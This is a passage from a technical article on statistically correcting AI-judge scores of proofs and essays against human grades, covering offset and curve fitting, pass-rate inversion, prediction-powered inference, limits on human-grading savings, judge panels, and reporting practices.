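Rao and Callison-Burch shifted the scores of both the judges and the human raters by their best constants on each of 31 criteria. The judges still fell more than 5 percentage points short of the raters on four criteria, including the factual accuracy of answers, where the gap was 13 points. Rao and Callison-Burch chose and tested these constants on the same grades, so a constant estimated in advance would probably do worse.

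### Fitting a line or a curve

A linear fit corrects compression as well as the offset. The researcher takes a set of human-scored items, called anchors, and finds the line that best predicts the human score from the judge's score:

$$\hat{x} = \bar{x} + r\frac{s_x}{s_y}(y - \bar{y})$$

If the judge's scores have a narrow spread, $s_x/s_y$ is large and the line spreads them further apart. The factor *r* shrinks the predictions towards the mean when the judge is unreliable.

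A monotone fit requires only that a higher judge score never predicts a lower human score, so the relationship need not be a straight line. The fit starts with the average human score at each judge score. Wherever the average falls as the judge score rises, it merges the neighbouring groups, and it repeats this until no average is lower than the one before it.

The table applies these corrections to the two invented judges from the section on single grades and gives the mean squared error that remains.

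| Correction | Erratic judge | Generous judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 10.7 |
| Subtract the offset | 6.8 | 3.6 |
| Linear fit | 6.1 | 0.8 |
| Monotone fit | 5.1 | 0 |

The generous judge always gives 4 to a proof worth 0 and 5 to a proof worth 1, so a curve can undo its errors completely. The erratic judge gives 5 to proofs that humans scored 0, 6 and 7, and no curve can separate proofs that have the same judge score. (Both fits use the same 12 proofs for fitting and testing, which flatters them.)

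A correction with a small average error can still give wrong pass/fail results. The linear fit turns the generous judge's 6 into 4.6, so two proofs that deserve to pass now fail. The monotone fit avoids this, but it can fit noise when there are few anchors.

Both fits also assume that the new work resembles the anchors. Correcting scores with Sunkavalli's anchor essays removed much of the judges' severity, but the anchors came from the same exam as the essays to be corrected. A curve fitted to one model's proofs may not work for proofs by another model whose mistakes are harder to spot.

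### Inverting the pass-rate formula

For pass/fail grades, the formula from the section on offsets gives the judge's pass rate *q* from the true pass rate *p*, the false-pass rate *F* and the false-fail rate *M*. Solving it for *p* gives

$$p = \frac{q - F}{1 - F - M}$$

On QEDBench, Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2 per cent of the proofs, with a false-pass rate of 74.8 per cent and a false-fail rate of about 2.5 per cent. The corrected pass rate is 0.154/0.227, or about 68 per cent, which matches the human graders' 67.7 per cent. The two have to match because both error rates come from the same proofs, so the formula is only useful for new proofs without human grades.

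The small denominator makes the corrected pass rate less precise. Suppose Maverick grades 272 proofs by a new model and again passes 90.2 per cent. That rate has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. Correcting it means dividing by 0.227, which multiplies the standard error by 4.4, to 7.9 points. Human grades for 35 of the proofs would give an equally precise estimate.

This calculation treats the error rates as known exactly. If researchers had estimated *F* from 100 proofs that human graders had marked as failing, the uncertainty in *F* would raise the standard error of the corrected rate to about 10 points.

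A larger danger is that the error rates differ between models. Maverick passed at most about 79 per cent of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proofs, as the section on offsets showed. With the overall error rates, the formula gives a true pass rate of at most 18 per cent, but humans passed 45 per cent, so the correction turns an overestimate into an underestimate.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into a maximum-likelihood estimate and lets them vary between groups of outputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that when a judge chooses between two answers, the judge's win rate is related to the human win rate by the same formula, so it needs the same correction.

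### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, makes no assumption about the pattern of the judge's errors. To estimate the average human score for one model's work, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Have the judge score every item.
2. Choose a random sample of *n* items and have humans score those too.
3. In the sample, calculate the mean of human score minus judge score.
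4. Add this mean difference to the judge's average over the other *N* items.

In symbols, the estimate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{rest}} y_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{sample}} (x_j - y_j)$$

and its variance is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(y)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(x-y)}{n}$$

The second term is the uncertainty in the correction. Subtracting an estimated offset and then treating the adjusted judge scores as human scores omits this term and makes the result look too precise.

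Suppose a judge scores 1,000 proofs out of 7, and humans score a random 100 of them. The judge averages 4.0 on the other 900 and scores one point too high on average in the sample, so the corrected average is 3.0. Human and judge scores both have a standard deviation of 2.5, and their differences have one of 1.5. These are the 95 per cent margins of error:

| Method | Margin |
|---|---|
| The 100 human scores alone | ±0.49 |
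| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.34 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | ±0.31 |
| Treating 1,000 adjusted judge scores as human scores | ±0.15 (too narrow) |

The weight in the third row controls how much the estimate relies on the judge. At 0 the estimate uses only the human scores, and at 1 it matches the plain method. Without a weight, a poor judge can make the estimate worse than the human scores alone. If human and judge scores have the same spread, this happens when their correlation falls below about 0.5.

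The method requires a random sample. If graders pick proofs that look doubtful, the mean difference won't represent the whole set. Arawjo also warns against adjusting the judge's prompt on the sampled items, because the judge will then fit them unusually well and its error will look too small.

The correction also applies only to an average and leaves individual scores unchanged, so it cannot help a student whose essay got the wrong mark.

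#### False findings despite high agreement

Arawjo built these corrections into evalstats, a free Python package for comparing AI systems, and ran simulations to test what happens without them. Some simulated judges favoured one of two equally good systems, for example because its answers were longer. A standard significance test should wrongly report a difference between equal systems 5 per cent of the time. With uncorrected pass/fail scores, it did so about 37 per cent of the time even at a kappa of 0.81. For scores on a five-point scale, the false-positive rate was highest at a quadratic kappa or intraclass correlation of 0.80 to 0.90 and returned to 5 per cent only above 0.99.

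High agreement does not cause these errors, since simulated judges without such a preference kept the rate at 5 per cent.

Arawjo found the same problem in 860 real essays from ELLIPSE on four topics, which were chosen because trained raters had scored them almost equally. Six small language models from different providers scored the essays, and their average had a quadratic kappa of 0.66 with the human scores on 30 randomly chosen essays per topic. On the five-point scale, the models' average was 0.15 points too high for one topic and 0.06 too low for another. These errors were enough to produce a statistically significant difference between topics in the uncorrected scores (*p* = 0.0002). After correction with the 120 human scores, the *p*-value was 0.31.

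When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different random samples of human-scored essays, the corrected version and an analysis that used only the human scores each reported a false difference 3.7 per cent of the time. The judges' scores therefore helped by adding precision, making each sample of 30 human scores about as informative as 47.

A correction can also reveal a real difference. In a constructed example, a judge that rewarded length rated a plain-writing feature 0.08 points worse out of 25, although the true effect was an improvement of 1.5 points. Correcting the judge's scores with 15 human scores for each version gave an estimated improvement of 1.43 points.

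### How many human grades a judge can save

With the best weight, *n* human scores and a judge together are worth as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - r^2\,\frac{N}{N+n}}$$

human scores, where *r* is the correlation between judge and human. In the example of 1,000 proofs, *r* is 0.82 and the 100 human scores are worth 253. If the judge scores an unlimited number of items, the multiplier approaches 1/(1 − *r*²), so the share of human grading that a judge can save is at most *r*².

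Arawjo recommends using a judge only if *r*² is at least 0.4 and advises against any use below 0.2. At 0.4, the judge makes the human sample as informative as one about 1.5 times its size. On QEDBench's scores from 0 to 1, GPT-5.2 Pro has an *r*² of 0.48, and Maverick has 0.25.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that for pass/fail grades, *r*² cannot exceed one half if the judge's agreement with humans is at least 50 per cent but no higher than the graded model's true pass rate. Using the judge can then reduce the number of human grades needed by at most half, however many items it scores. They also proved that when items are chosen at random for human grading, no other unbiased method can do better than weighted prediction-powered inference.

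A small example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 proofs right, and the judge agrees with humans on 90 of the 100. The judge then makes ten mistakes, as many as there are bad proofs. If it catches all ten bad proofs but also fails ten good ones, only half of its fails are correct, and *r*² is 0.44. This *r*² approaches 0.5 as bad proofs become rarer, as long as the number of mistakes still equals the number of bad proofs. A judge that passes everything also agrees with humans on 90 proofs, but its grades don't distinguish good proofs from bad ones.

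The limit matters most for the newest models, which may be better at mathematics than the judge. It doesn't apply when grading is much easier than solving, as it may be with a good marking scheme. Even then, using a judge may save little human grading. GPT-5.2 Pro agreed with humans on 81.8 per cent of QEDBench's proofs, well above the models' overall pass rate of 67.7 per cent, so the theorem sets no limit for the set as a whole. But the judge's error rates imply an *r*² of only 0.32 for pass/fail grades, so it could save at most about a third of the human grading.

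Dorner and colleagues found similar results on two older benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, strong judges giving right-or-wrong verdicts exceeded the factor of two only when they graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 never exceeded that factor as a judge.

These savings apply to grading one model. Comparing several models requires human grades for each, preferably on the same problems. Arawjo suggests at least 30 per model, but that may not be enough to distinguish models with similar pass rates. With 30 human grades and GPT-5.2 Pro's verdicts on all 272 QEDBench problems, a model's corrected pass rate would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

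### Panels and repeated runs

Averaging several judges, or several runs of one judge, needs no human grades. How much it helps depends on whether the errors are independent. If each score has error variance $e^2$ and any two errors have correlation *c*, the average of *k* scores has error variance

$$e^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{k}\right)$$

Adding more scores reduces only the second part. With *c* = 0.7, five scores reduce the standard deviation of the error by 13 per cent, and an unlimited number would reduce it by 16 per cent. Adding scores does not reduce any leniency that all the judges share.

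Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured error correlations for judges that chose the better of two answers. On LLMBar, a deliberately difficult benchmark, the errors in repeated runs of one judge correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3 per cent of the time with a single run, 47.5 per cent with a majority vote of three runs and 48.2 per cent with a majority vote of five.

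All the repeated-run panels together provide better evidence than that example, in which the model did worse than a coin toss and five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43 per cent. Across the panels, predictions that assumed independent errors missed the actual accuracy by a median of 8 to 9 percentage points, while predictions that accounted for the correlation between errors missed it by less than one. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

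Rao and Callison-Burch found shared errors even between different kinds of judge. They selected the grades on which Jev was most confident but wrong, and checked the grades three language models had given the same work. The language model had made the same mistake in 96 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the errors were independent. The median of several judges' grades was never significantly more accurate than the best judge's grades alone.

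#### Letting a minority reject

If judges tend to miss errors, a majority vote will miss them too. Jain and colleagues instead let a minority of their 14 judges reject a comment on a student's program. They tested how well each method estimated the share of valid comments from each of six models. The largest error was 17.6 percentage points for the worst single judge and 4.8 for the majority vote. It fell to 2.8 when they rejected every comment that at least four judges called invalid.

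The veto still caught only 30.9 per cent of invalid comments, compared with 19.2 per cent for the majority vote. Its estimates are accurate because two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. Of every 100 comments, about seven or eight were invalid, and the veto wrongly accepted about five of these while wrongly rejecting about four valid ones. If half the comments had been invalid, the same error rates would have produced an estimate of 82 per cent valid when the true figure was 50 per cent. Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to find that four votes was the best threshold.

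A strict panel can be too harsh when grading proofs. Grayzel counted a proof in ProofBench as passed only if all three cheap judges passed it. Humans had also passed 89 per cent of the proofs the panel passed, but the panel passed only 58.5 per cent of the proofs humans passed, down from 78 per cent on the first benchmark. In total, the panel passed about 62 proofs, compared with 94 for humans. Such a panel is useful for finding proofs that are probably correct, but not for estimating how many are correct.

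#### Estimating every judge's error rates together

Jain and colleagues' other remedy applies the pass-rate formula to all the judges at once. Each of 14 judges graded the comments of 14 models, which gives 196 pass rates. The method estimates the 14 true pass rates and 28 judge error rates that best reproduce those rates while matching the human labels for a few of the models. With five labelled models, the largest error was 1.2 percentage points.

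This is less than half the veto's error, but the test was not very demanding. Five of the six models with human labels had true rates between 92.8 and 95.4 per cent, so a guess of 93 per cent for each would have been off by at most 2.4 points. The sixth, GPT-4, was a harder case at 86.5 per cent. The method also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model, which is false for Maverick on QEDBench.

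### What to report

A reader needs much more than a single agreement figure to decide whether a judge suits a given use. Reporting each item in this table prevents a particular mistake.

| What to state | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Whether agreement is over single grades or model averages, and how many of each | Reading ProofAutoGrader's 0.93 over 14 averages as accuracy on single proofs |
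| The signed offset | Taking a high correlation as proof that the scores are at the right level |
| The offset for each graded model | Trusting a ranking that depends on the judge's leniency towards one model |
| False-pass and false-fail rates, with the pass mark | Treating a nearly correct pass rate as a sign of accurate verdicts |
| Who the human graders were and what materials they had | Assuming that agreement with crowdworkers means agreement with experts |
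| How well the humans agreed before discussing their grades | Blaming the judge for noise in the human scores, or excusing its errors as noise |
| The judge's exact version, prompt and reference material | Mistaking a change of judge for a change in the work |

The offset needs its own line because it can be large even when agreement is high. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 85 per cent agreement on pass/fail grades can have an offset of up to 15 percentage points in either direction. If the offsets for two models go in opposite directions, the judge could reverse the ranking of models as much as 30 points apart.

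They also describe an extreme case in which a judge's answers are the answer key for a true-or-false test. If every graded model gets right everything that the judge gets right, each additional correct answer is marked wrong, and the ranking is exactly reversed.

Offsets for particular models can be large even when a judge looks good overall. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested three judges on solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and o4-mini was much closer to the human graders than o3-mini was. But in a comparison that took the human scores into account, o4-mini gave solutions by OpenAI's models 41.3 per cent more points, while Claude 3.7 gave them 8.1 per cent more and o3-mini gave them 3.7 per cent fewer.

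The judge model's version matters even when the newer release is expected to be better. Yang and colleagues compared successive releases of MiniMax on four sets of judgments and found no statistically significant improvement from one release to the next.

Reports should also state how many of the judge's responses a program could not read, and how the analysis handled them. In the study by Jain and colleagues, 9.7 per cent of the verdicts were missing at first, mostly because of formatting problems. Repairing the data reduced the majority vote's largest error from 14.8 to 4.8 percentage points, with no change to the judges.
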